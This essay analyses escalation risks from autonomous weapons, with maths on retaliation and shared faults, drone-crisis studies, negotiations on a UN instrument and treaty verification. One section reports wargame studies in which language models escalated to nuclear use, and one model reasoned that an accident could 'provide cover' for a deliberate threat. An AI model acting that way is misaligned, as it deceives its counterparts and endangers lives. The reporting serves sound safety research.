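Suppose that two countries have systems that retaliate automatically, and that each attack provokes *r* attacks in reply on average. One mistaken attack provokes *r* replies, those provoke *r*² more, and so on. If *r* is below 1, the exchange dies out after an average of

1 / (1 − *r*)

attacks in total, which is 5 when *r* is 0.8. If *r* is 1.5, the exchange tends to grow, and ten rounds of replies bring the expected total to about 171 attacks. If each round takes 30 seconds, that takes five minutes.

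Neither country can measure this growth by testing its own system alone. If one system replies to each attack with an average of 0.5 attacks and the other with 3, the exchange grows by half every two rounds, even though the first system seems restrained. The pricing programs of two Amazon booksellers interacted in a similar way in 2011. One kept setting its price at about 1.27 times its rival's, and the other at 0.998 times, which raised the price of a biology textbook about flies to more than $23 million. The increase took weeks, so people had time to stop it, but nobody was checking the prices.

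The weapons described earlier don't retaliate automatically, so a rapid exchange of this kind would require governments to let machines do so. But systems can also trigger each other's attacks without any instruction to retaliate. Suppose a radar-hunting munition patrols near a border, and an air-defence battery on the other side automatically switches on its radar to track it. The munition identifies the radar as a target and dives, and the battery fires at the munition. Two countries that were at peace have now exchanged fire, even though both systems worked as their designers intended.

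### What the 2010 flash crash can show

Paul Scharre compares interactions between autonomous weapons to the "flash crash" on American financial markets on 6 May 2010, as do Altmann and Sauer. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* lists "flash wars" among the risks that people commonly expect from military AI.

According to American regulators, the crash began when an investment firm used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts worth about $4.1 billion. The program sold faster when others traded more, regardless of the price. High-frequency traders' programs bought contracts and quickly resold them to one another, which increased trading volume, so the first program sold faster. At its lowest point the Dow Jones share index was down about 9 per cent on the day. The futures exchange's software halted trading in the contract for five seconds, after which the contract's price began to recover. Exchanges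 later cancelled more than 20,000 share trades made at absurd prices.

The crash is good evidence that programs that seem sensible on their own can together produce a result nobody wanted, but much weaker evidence about how fast a war would spread. A trading order costs almost nothing and takes effect in a fraction of a second, whereas a weapon has to reach its target and can usually be used only once. A drone flying at 50 metres a second needs 33 minutes to cover 100 kilometres. Governments may therefore have time to intervene in a long-range exchange, but not when opposing drones or ships are a few hundred metres apart.

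In other ways war is more dangerous than trading. An exchange can halt all trading, but no authority above two hostile governments can halt their weapons, and nobody can undo an attack that has killed people. Armies also hide how their systems work, so neither side can easily find out how those systems will interact. The comparison helps identify a possible danger, but we can't use it to estimate how likely a flash war is.

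### One fault in 1,000 weapons

Suppose a country keeps 1,000 autonomous weapons active, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance per day of making a wrongful attack. If the faults are independent, such as worn parts in individual weapons, there will be one wrongful attack every ten days on average. If a single fault in shared software causes all the wrongful attacks, the average number per day is the same, but all 1,000 weapons attack at once about every 27 years.

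| | Independent faults | One shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Average wrongful attacks per day | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Average time between incidents | 10 days | about 27 years |
| Attacks per incident | 1 | 1,000 |
| Chance of an incident in a 30-day crisis | 95% | 0.3% |

How the rival government interprets an attack may matter more than the average. Suppose its officers know these fault rates and believe that, on any day of a crisis, there is a 1 in 100 chance of a deliberate attack by a single weapon and the same chance of a deliberate attack by all 1,000. If one weapon attacks, an accident is about ten times as likely as a deliberate attack, but if 1,000 attack together, a deliberate attack is about 100 times as likely as an accident. The rival could then reasonably conclude that a war had started, and it would be wrong about 1 time in 100.

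A clean service record is weak evidence that weapons do not share a fault. Even with such a fault, the 1,000 weapons would have about a 96 per cent chance of getting through a year without an incident. Because a shared fault affects every weapon on the same day, a year of service counts as 365 independent trials rather than 365,000. A year without an incident therefore rules out, at 95 per cent confidence, only daily rates above about 1 in 122.

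Some shared faults would appear in only some of the weapons at first. For example, a fault triggered by fog would appear first in the weapons that fly into fog, and the army might be able to recall the rest. A date error or a bad software update could affect every weapon at once, so it is safer to install an update on a few weapons first. An enemy who discovers a shared fault can choose when to trigger it, so the 27-year average no longer applies.

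The army could also buy two kinds of software from separate developers and install each on 500 weapons. If their faults were unrelated, each incident would involve 500 weapons, and one would happen about every 14 years. An incident of that size might still look like the start of a war. The faults may also be related, because separate teams can find the same parts of a problem difficult. In a 1986 experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 programmers or teams separately wrote versions of the same program, and their programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would explain.

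### When nobody is on board

Governments may be more willing to use force if it puts none of their own people at risk. UNIDIR (2023), the United Nations' disarmament research institute, warns that armed drones may lower the political threshold for using force by making it seem less risky. Autonomous weapons could lower it further because they also need fewer trained pilots. *Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2022) cites studies in which American presidents, officials and the public were more willing to deploy drones than crewed aircraft.

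His own experiments on what happens after a country loses a drone suggest that unmanned systems can also calm a crisis. He randomly divided 28 people with military experience into seven teams. Each had 30 minutes to plan the American response after a fictional country shot down an unarmed US reconnaissance aircraft over an ally's territory. He told four teams that the aircraft was a Predator drone, and the other three that it was a crewed plane and all four crew members had died.

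None of the four drone teams recommended military strikes, while all three teams with crewed aircraft did. The drone teams preferred responses such as diplomatic protests, threats of sanctions and a show of force. "We are not going to war over a Predator," one team concluded. Seven teams is a very small sample, but the result is hard to dismiss as luck. If the type of aircraft made no difference and three of the seven teams were going to recommend strikes anyway, random assignment would have put all three in the crewed group only 1 time in 35.

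Lin-Greenberg also surveyed 158 American officers. They favoured milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even if the pilot was rescued. Deaths therefore don't seem to explain the whole difference.

Two real cases fit this pattern. When Turkey destroyed a Russian drone in October 2015, Russia publicly ignored it, but after Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet the following month, Russia launched airstrikes on Turkish-backed rebels in Syria. In June 2019 Iran destroyed an American Global Hawk drone worth about $130 million, and the United States responded with a cyberattack. The World's *Ladder theory part I* (2022) argues that the crisis didn't lead to a wider war because the aircraft was a drone. That probably helped, but the loss of the drone still nearly led to airstrikes, which President Trump said he had called off shortly before they were due to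 begin, after hearing that they might kill 150 people.

The experiments tested how Americans respond to losing an unarmed drone, not how a country would respond when an autonomous weapon kills its people. That country would have much the same reasons for anger as the teams that lost a crew, even though the weapon had nobody on board. The players were mostly officers, who prepare options for elected leaders but don't face voters, and nobody really died. Lin-Greenberg accepts that wargames can show which responses are plausible but can't predict a crisis.

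Restraint after losing a drone could also encourage rivals to shoot at more of them. Lin-Greenberg argues in *Game of Drones* that drones make clashes more frequent but less intense. The overall risk of war depends on both effects. Suppose two countries clash twice a year using crewed aircraft, and each clash has a 2 per cent chance of leading to war. The total risk is about 4 per cent a year. If they use drones and clash six times a year, the total falls to about 3 per cent if each clash has a 0.5 per cent chance of leading to war, but rises to about 6 per cent if each has a 1 per cent chance. Nobody has measured the real rates. Wong and colleagues' finding that crewed systems may deter attacks better is consistent with Lin-Greenberg's argument, since an attacker has less to fear from destroying an uncrewed system.

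### Cheap attacks in large numbers

An army that flies its drones by remote control needs a pilot for nearly every drone in the air. In June 2025, Ukraine attacked Russian air bases with 117 drones hidden in lorries, and President Zelensky said that as many operators took part. With autonomous drones, a few people could launch an attack of that size.

Large numbers of drones can overwhelm a defence. Suppose a base has 100 interceptors, each with a 90 per cent chance of destroying a drone. Against 50 drones, the defenders can fire two at each, and on average 0.5 drones get through. Against 500, they destroy about 90, and 410 get through. With ten times as many drones, about 820 times as many get through. Cheap guns or interceptor drones could reduce the attacker's advantage, provided the defenders have enough of them.

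Such weapons could also encourage each side to attack first. If 500 drones are stored in one warehouse, a single missile may destroy them, so a commander who expects an attack has a reason to launch them first. The rival knows this and has a reason to hit the warehouse early. Spreading the drones across many hiding places would make waiting safer for both sides.

Mass attacks don't always require autonomy. Russia has launched hundreds of long-range drones at Ukraine in a night, mostly at coordinates that people had selected. Autonomous target selection is more useful against moving vehicles and people. Mass attacks with autonomous weapons may not be more destructive than existing attacks. Four hundred drones with 2-kilogram warheads carry 800 kilograms of explosive in total, comparable to a few large bombs. They could do less damage to a city than those bombs but kill more people if each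 drone hit a different person.

### Language models in charge of imaginary countries

Other researchers have tested how AI behaves when it plays the role of a government. Their results are more relevant to AI that advises a headquarters than to a drone's recognition software, which doesn't make foreign policy decisions.

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had eight copies of a language model each run an imaginary country. On each of 14 simulated days, every copy chose from 27 actions that ranged from trade negotiations to nuclear attack. The researchers tested five models in three scenarios, running each combination ten times. One scenario was neutral, one followed an invasion and one followed a cyberattack.

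All the models tended to build up their armed forces, and none showed a statistically significant decline in escalation over the two weeks. In some runs the escalation score jumped by more than 50 per cent in a day. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 took no nuclear action in any scenario. In the neutral scenario, GPT-3.5 took an average of 1.2 nuclear actions per run, which was 0.21 per cent of its total actions.

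These models date from 2023, and Rivera and colleagues present their study as a proof of concept whose results probably depend on the prompts. Using one model for all eight countries may also have affected the results, because the countries all shared any tendency to retaliate. Real governments would probably use different models, and people would make at least some of the decisions. *Human vs. Machine* (2024) compared language models with 107 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. According to Payne's summary of that research in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), the models were significantly more aggressive than the people and highly sensitive to how the scenario was framed.

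Payne had newer models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. The players sometimes reduced the level of violence, but they never chose any of the eight options that involved a concession.

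All-out nuclear war happened three times in the games. Gemini chose it once. The other two cases came from a rule that occasionally replaced a player's choice with a more extreme one, to represent an accident or a misunderstanding. GPT-5.2 had chosen a nuclear campaign in one of those games and a final nuclear warning in the other.

This accident rule is the part of the experiment most relevant to autonomous weapons. Only the player whose action had changed knew it was an accident, and the opponent saw only the action. A government whose ship is hit by another country's malfunctioning weapon would face the same uncertainty about whether the attack was deliberate. Some models tried to exploit their accidents. In one game, Claude reasoned that its accidental escalation might "provide cover" for a deliberate nuclear threat.

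Time pressure may also have mattered. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the particular scenarios they were built into.

League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, got a different result. They had models play two nuclear-armed countries in a border dispute, and the models avoided war, even when one country was given new tactical nuclear weapons. The models used nuclear weapons only when that country had an explicit goal of settling the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times. Their models also wrote their own moves, whereas Payne's chose from a list, so League and Dawson can't tell whether the goals or the lists explain the difference from Payne's results.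 They propose a few hundred runs with one model and one scenario, varying the goals and the use of lists separately.

If the goals explain the difference, that is only partly reassuring, because armed forces would give a planning system goals too. But nobody in a simulation can die, and Payne notes that no one proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions. In League and Dawson's Napoleonic games, France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever had happened earlier, so a model may repeat history where a government would respond to its actual situation. The experiments are good evidence that some models escalate under some instructions, and a reason to test any AI adviser under deadlines and with different goals, but we can't learn from them how often governments would follow its advice.

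### Pauses, hotlines and rules for encounters

A trading halt stopped the flash crash, and a similar rule could restrain weapons. Because no exchange can halt two armies, each government would have to limit its own systems. It could let them intercept incoming weapons automatically but require a person to approve any strike on the other side's launchers or territory. This would prevent a series of automatic retaliatory strikes even if the rival did not adopt the same rule. Commanders will object that their own launchers may be destroyed while they wait. That is a real risk if the launchers are exposed, but hiding or moving them may be better than letting a machine decide to retaliate.

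A pause could also limit the damage from a fault that many weapons share. After one unexplained attack, the army could suspend every weapon with the same software until engineers had checked the software. Weapons without a radio link would not receive the order, so they would need short missions that end automatically. But if one suspicious incident can ground an entire fleet, an enemy has a reason to cause such incidents. Missile defences may therefore need a backup with different software before commanders can safely suspend them.

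A hotline is too slow to stop a five-minute exchange, but it can affect what governments do in the next hour. The United States and the Soviet Union set one up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. After an accident with an autonomous weapon, the caller would need to know which weapons were active, what they had attacked and whether more attacks were coming. The other side would also have to answer. In February 2023, after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon said that China's defence minister had declined a call from his American counterpart.

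The person who answers also has to believe the caller, and an attacker might falsely claim an accident to delay retaliation. The caller can be more convincing by taking a visible step that an attacker would not want to take, such as recalling the remaining drones. In the earlier example, the rival thought that an attack by 1,000 weapons was about 100 times as likely to be deliberate as accidental. Suppose that a government always recalls its remaining drones after an accident, but would do so only 1 time in 200 after a deliberate attack. Once the rival sees the recall, it should raise its estimate of the chance of an accident from about 1 per cent to about 67 per cent.

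Rules for encounters could prevent some of these incidents. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* proposes an Autonomous Incidents Agreement, under which countries would share information about their deployment of military systems that use machine learning. Its model is the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, which required American and Soviet ships to keep clear of one another, signal their intentions and refrain from simulated attacks. The new agreement could also build on existing talks between the United States and China about incidents at sea.

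Uncrewed boats could follow some of these rules well. Staying 500 metres from a foreign warship requires only measurements of distance and movement, so a simple monitor like the one described earlier could enforce it. Radio calls are harder to handle because nobody on board can answer them. Countries would need an agreed signal that identifies a boat as uncrewed, and a way to reach its controller quickly.

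Navies may dislike such a signal. Lin-Greenberg's findings suggest that a rival would be more willing to shoot at a boat it knew was uncrewed. But the rival's commanders would also know from the signal that a boat coming too close had no crew to explain its behaviour, which might persuade them to call its controller before firing. Such rules would probably have little influence once a war had begun. They would be most useful in peacetime and early in a crisis, when both governments still want to avoid fighting.

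## What states have proposed and agreed

Two rivals can agree on rules for their own encounters, but limits on the weapons need wider agreement. States have discussed such limits since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the treaty that contains the mine rules described earlier. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new rule. In September 2026 they agreed on elements for a possible instrument. In November they gave themselves two years to develop it, without deciding whether it will be legally binding.

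### Ban some weapons and limit the rest

Most supporters of new rules want a two-tier approach that bans some autonomous weapons and restricts the others. The ICRC would ban weapons whose effects users can't predict and weapons that target people. For the second ban, its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes a clause covering any weapon "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact" of a person, which is close to the legal definition of an anti-personnel mine. Because the clause depends on what triggers the weapon, it wouldn't cover one that targets tanks, even if the attack killed their crews.

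The ICRC doubts that autonomous weapons could attack people in realistic combat without a significant risk of unlawfully hitting civilians, or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. It also expects such weapons to spread to police forces and criminals. The point about surrender is persuasive, given the limits of sensors described earlier. But the ban would also require armies to give up lawful attacks on soldiers who are still fighting.

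The ICRC's second tier would limit the remaining weapons to attacking military objectives "by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars. Unlike the requisitioned vehicle described earlier, these objects rarely lose their military status before the weapon arrives. The rule would not protect the neutral frigate in the earlier safety argument, because the munition can't distinguish the frigate's radar from the enemy's.

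### The drafts compared

A group of government experts, the GGE on LAWS, met formally for 30 days between 2024 and 2026 to discuss elements of an instrument. UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists full drafts dated 18 December 2025 and 5 June, 7 July and 3 September 2026, followed by the final report. The official adoption date is 4 September, but the Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) gives 5 September, probably because the chair had stopped the clock so talks could run past midnight.

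| Subject | December 2025 draft | June to 3 September 2026 | 4 September, from participants' and press accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreseeable effects | No use if users can't anticipate and limit the effects as the law requires | Kept | Still in the text hours before adoption |
| Predictability and reliability | Neither word appears | Both required | Requirement removed |
| Testing | States "should" test, including with realistic simulations | "Realistic and variable" environments in July; both adjectives under dispute by September | Safeguards throughout a weapon's life; test wording not reported |
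| Area and duration | Limits on both, within a defined perimeter; no figures | Users must be able to limit both; no figures | Measures of control kept; exact limits not reported |
| Number of attacks | Limited; no figure | Missing from the chair's suggested wording by 1 September | Not reported |
| Types of target | Military objects only | Restriction to objectives by nature gone by July | Not reported |

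The group had already agreed in 2023 that states should limit the types of targets and the duration and scope of operations, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopts 2023 report*. But the drafts set no maximum area or duration. The ICRC pointed out on 1 September that the clause required only that users "can" set limits. Like the American directive, it would have allowed a search of a whole province. In the same United Nations transcript, Bangladesh worried that such wording would turn essential safeguards into options, while Canada said the measures were not existing or cumulative obligations.

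Several delegations wanted to restore the cap on the number of attacks. It still limits the harm when a weapon strays outside its area, as in the earlier swarm example, though other delegations considered the cap redundant.

On the last day, the chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, clarified the definition by stating for the record that a weapon counts as autonomous because of what it can do, regardless of what its designers mainly intended. According to the United Nations transcript, he also distinguished between a particular formation that people have identified and a category of targets from which the weapon itself chooses. The American directive makes the same distinction.

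### When "predictable" and "reliable" disappeared

Acheson (2026), in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*, describes a meeting on 28 January at which some participants complained that agreed language on predictability, traceability and reliability was missing. The wording was later restored, but the Washington Post reported that, at the end of the September talks, American and Russian diplomats removed the requirement for weapons to work in a "predictable" and "reliable" manner.

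The December draft by the GGE on LAWS says that the people responsible for using a weapon should be able to anticipate and control its effects adequately, but it does not use the words "predictable" or "reliable". By July, according to the ICRC, paragraph 39(c) of the draft required weapons' identification, selection and engagement functions to be adequately predictable and reliable. The chair says in a machine-made transcript (United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026) that he built the July draft on his text of 5 June, so the words had returned by then.

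The chair later dropped "adequate" because he thought it ambiguous. He also added that a weapon's effects, as well as its operation, had to be predictable, according to a United Nations transcript. On 2 September Australia, Singapore and Japan asked him to restore "adequately" or "sufficiently". The clause did need a qualifier, because no weapon is perfectly reliable, but either word would have let each state decide for itself what was adequate. In the same debate, according to another United Nations transcript, the British delegate said that predictable, explainable and traceable were widely used technical terms without distinct legal meanings. Ukraine's delegate thought that any responsible user would want a reliable and predictable weapon.

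On the morning of 3 September the chair circulated his revised draft. According to the United Nations transcript, he acknowledged that some delegations did not regard the disputed terms as agreed law, but he kept them and added an explanation of each. If the Post is right that the adopted report omitted the terms, delegations removed them in the last day and a half.

The paragraph numbers also suggest late cuts. On 3 September, legal reviews were in paragraph 38 and the elements ran to paragraph 47. The next day, Türkiye's delegate, stating her country's reservations, placed legal reviews in paragraph 37 and the recommendations that follow the elements in paragraph 46. Unless the transcript is wrong, delegations had deleted or merged at least two paragraphs. A week later, in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Austria complained of "important paragraphs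 deleted" and of changes, some of them fundamental, that a few delegations had introduced at the last minute.

Austria didn't name those delegations. The Post's three anonymous sources said they were the United States and Russia. Fakti.bg, which relays the Post's account, says the two delegations worked for about 15 hours in closed session, each with about ten lawyers. They reportedly removed a requirement for a person to check certain targets before a strike and the December draft's clause on ethical considerations. This is more plausible because an American delegate said on 3 September that the remaining work was to state existing law accurately and to mark clearly anything that wasn't law.

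On 3 September the chair had removed another paragraph, under which states would have refrained from making, acquiring or transferring weapons that nobody could use lawfully. He removed it because some delegations would not accept the word "shall", and he feared that "should" would weaken existing duties. Austria, Brazil and Belgium regretted the deletion.

### What the missing words would have added

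A speaker for Utrecht University argued on 2 September that removing the disputed clause would not lose its substance. The speaker said that if the law bans weapons whose effects users can't anticipate, it already requires predictability, and that the clauses on testing and performance cover reliability.

This argument is at least partly right about predictability but less convincing about reliability, because users can correctly predict that a weapon will often fail. The radar-hunting munition in the first example would make about half its attacks on the wrong object, and a commander who knew the figures could predict that. The law on distinction and proportionality might forbid the attack, but only at the moment of use. A reliability requirement would have applied earlier, to the people who develop and buy the weapon, and given testers a standard to test against.

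Even so, the deleted clause, like the American directive, would not have specified how reliable a weapon must be. Whether testing is mandatory may matter as much as the adjectives used to describe it. The December draft said states "should" carry out testing, and Stop Killer Robots' *Box IV* (2026) asked them to make it an obligation.

### Two more years

The CCW's parties hold a review conference every five years. At the 2021 conference, they could agree only on ten days of further talks in 2022. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021) held Russia, the United States, India and Israel mainly responsible for blocking a mandate to negotiate a treaty.

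Varella (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*, reports that the number of states ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft rose from over 40 to over 70 during one week in March 2026. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted 66 of the 128 CCW parties among them. In October, 163 states backed a resolution in a UN General Assembly committee calling for negotiations on an instrument, but a vote there does not commit a state to a binding treaty.

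At the 2026 conference, seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and New Zealand, proposed opening negotiations on a binding agreement, according to NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026). The conference ended on 21 November without agreeing to this. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, citing Swiss radio and television, reports that some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so the parties settled on "develop". The expert group now has two years to develop an instrument and may recommend what legal force it should have, including whether to make it a binding protocol.

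*UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (Anews, 2026) reports that the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a "significant achievement", although the Secretary-General had wanted a binding instrument by the end of 2026. The ICRC called the outcome a missed opportunity.

The change of verb may matter less than the reaction suggests. Because the parties decide by consensus, a mandate to negotiate would not have obliged any of them to accept the result, and the new mandate still allows them to make the result binding. But it delays the argument about legal force for up to two years and creates no restrictions in the meantime, while armies go on buying these weapons.

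### A treaty or existing law

Both camps accept that existing humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons, but they disagree about whether it is enough. Austria wants a protocol partly because separate national interpretations could undermine the law. Human Rights Watch argues in *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), published with Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots, that states should act before the weapons become entrenched in military practice. That concern seems reasonable, because an army that has stocked a weapon and trained crews to use it will be much less willing to accept a ban.

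Russia sees no convincing reason for new restrictions. It says that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm of war and that each state should choose how people control them. That possible benefit is a reason not to ban all autonomous weapons, but the two-tier proposal wouldn't ban them all. Türkiye joined the September consensus on the understanding that the text created no new obligations, and said the group's work should not be a step towards a binding instrument.

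The United States has objected to particular wording as well as to a treaty. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records its view that "context-appropriate human judgment and control" was a new term that existing law did not require and that states understood in different ways. In March 2026 the United States proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. Its complaint about ambiguity is partly fair, but "good faith" and "care" are no easier to define, and a commander can act in good faith while relying on a flawed test report.

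Singapore objected to wording that implied constant human control, because an air-defence crew may have only seconds to react. The ICRC agreed that the law does not necessarily require direct control over the weapon, which narrows part of this dispute. The law requires people to control the weapon's effects in a particular attack, which they can do by choosing the target type, place and time beforehand.

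A treaty that only repeated existing law would add fairly little to the evidence commanders have about a weapon. It would add more if it included rules that the law now lacks, such as the ban on targeting people, the restriction to objects that are military by nature, or a maximum number of attacks. But reluctant states have the most reason to resist those rules.

States that want such rules could negotiate them outside the CCW, as others did for anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. This would avoid the veto, but the United States, Russia and China joined neither of those treaties. A strict treaty without the main military powers would bind its members and might still influence those powers, while a weak treaty that they joined would cover far more of the weapons. It is hard to predict which would protect more civilians.

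### The 2023 Political Declaration

In February 2023 the United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a set of voluntary commitments. More than 50 states had endorsed it by the end of 2024, but Russia and China had not.

The declaration covers military AI in general, including software that advises commanders. It therefore applies to programs such as Maven, which fall outside the UN definition as long as a person selects the target. It calls on states to give AI systems explicit, well-defined uses and to test them rigorously within those uses throughout their lives. For systems that keep learning, states should also check that critical safety features have not deteriorated.

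Tying the tests to stated uses is a strength. If an army defines a munition's use as attacking warship radars on the open sea, it can't treat those test results as evidence that the munition works in a harbour. The December UN draft also refers to "expected use", but doesn't require anyone to define that use so explicitly. But each government writes its own definition, and one such as "attacking vehicles in all terrain" would be explicit and still permit almost anything. The declaration also sets no failure rate and gives outsiders no way to check the tests.

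### Checking a limit that exists only in software

Suppose a treaty confined a type of munition to 10 square kilometres and allowed it to misidentify no more than 1 in 1,000 civilian vehicles as military. Inspectors could take the munition apart and find nothing wrong, but its owner could load different software after they left. Watching a test would not be enough either, because the software could behave differently when tested. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software recognised an official emissions test and reduced pollution during it. Researchers noticed the discrepancy by measuring emissions on the road.

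The December draft did not provide for outside inspection. It encouraged states to share their legal review practices voluntarily and required them to investigate possible violations internally. Britain argued that sharing these practices would build international confidence in the reviews. It may, but other states would learn only how the weapons are reviewed, not what they do. At the January meeting, a participant also noted that the draft had borrowed a clause from the Convention on Cluster Munitions that lets states keep some banned weapons for training, but had left out that treaty's reporting duties.

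Utrecht University made a more concrete proposal in September. Its speaker, who also represented the Asia Pacific Institute for Law and Security, suggested that states keep records, such as operational logs, detailed enough for them to review how a weapon had functioned. As worded, the proposal would help a state investigate itself. Outsiders could use the logs for verification only if they could see and trust them.

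Random checks could make it practical to verify that munitions stay inside their permitted area. If inspectors chose 59 missions at random from an army's full list and found from the logs that the munitions had stayed inside their area every time, they could conclude with 95 per cent confidence that no more than 5 per cent of all missions had broken the limit. They would also have to count the munitions in store and compare the number with the missions listed, because an army could otherwise leave its violations off the list.

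The army might also falsify a log or redraw the permitted area after a bad strike. To guard against redrawing, it could publish a digital fingerprint of the mission file before launch. This short code changes if anyone alters the file, but doesn't reveal what is in it. After a disputed strike, an investigator could check the file against the fingerprint, and check whether the crater is inside the permitted area recorded in the file. A matching fingerprint would prove that the army had not changed the file, but not that the munition had used it.

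Reliability is much harder to verify than compliance with limits on area. A log can show that a munition attacked something it classified as a tank, but not whether the target was a tank. Inspectors would need the test data or a chance to run their own tests. Türkiye insisted that nothing in the September report required states to share source code or training data, and other states would also want to keep such information from their enemies.

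A neutral laboratory could reduce that problem by testing the software on recordings that the owner had not seen and publishing only whether it passed. It could also fingerprint the tested version so that investigators could later compare it with software from a captured or unexploded munition. But states would first have to agree on a pass mark and on which recordings represent war, and each significant update would need a new test.
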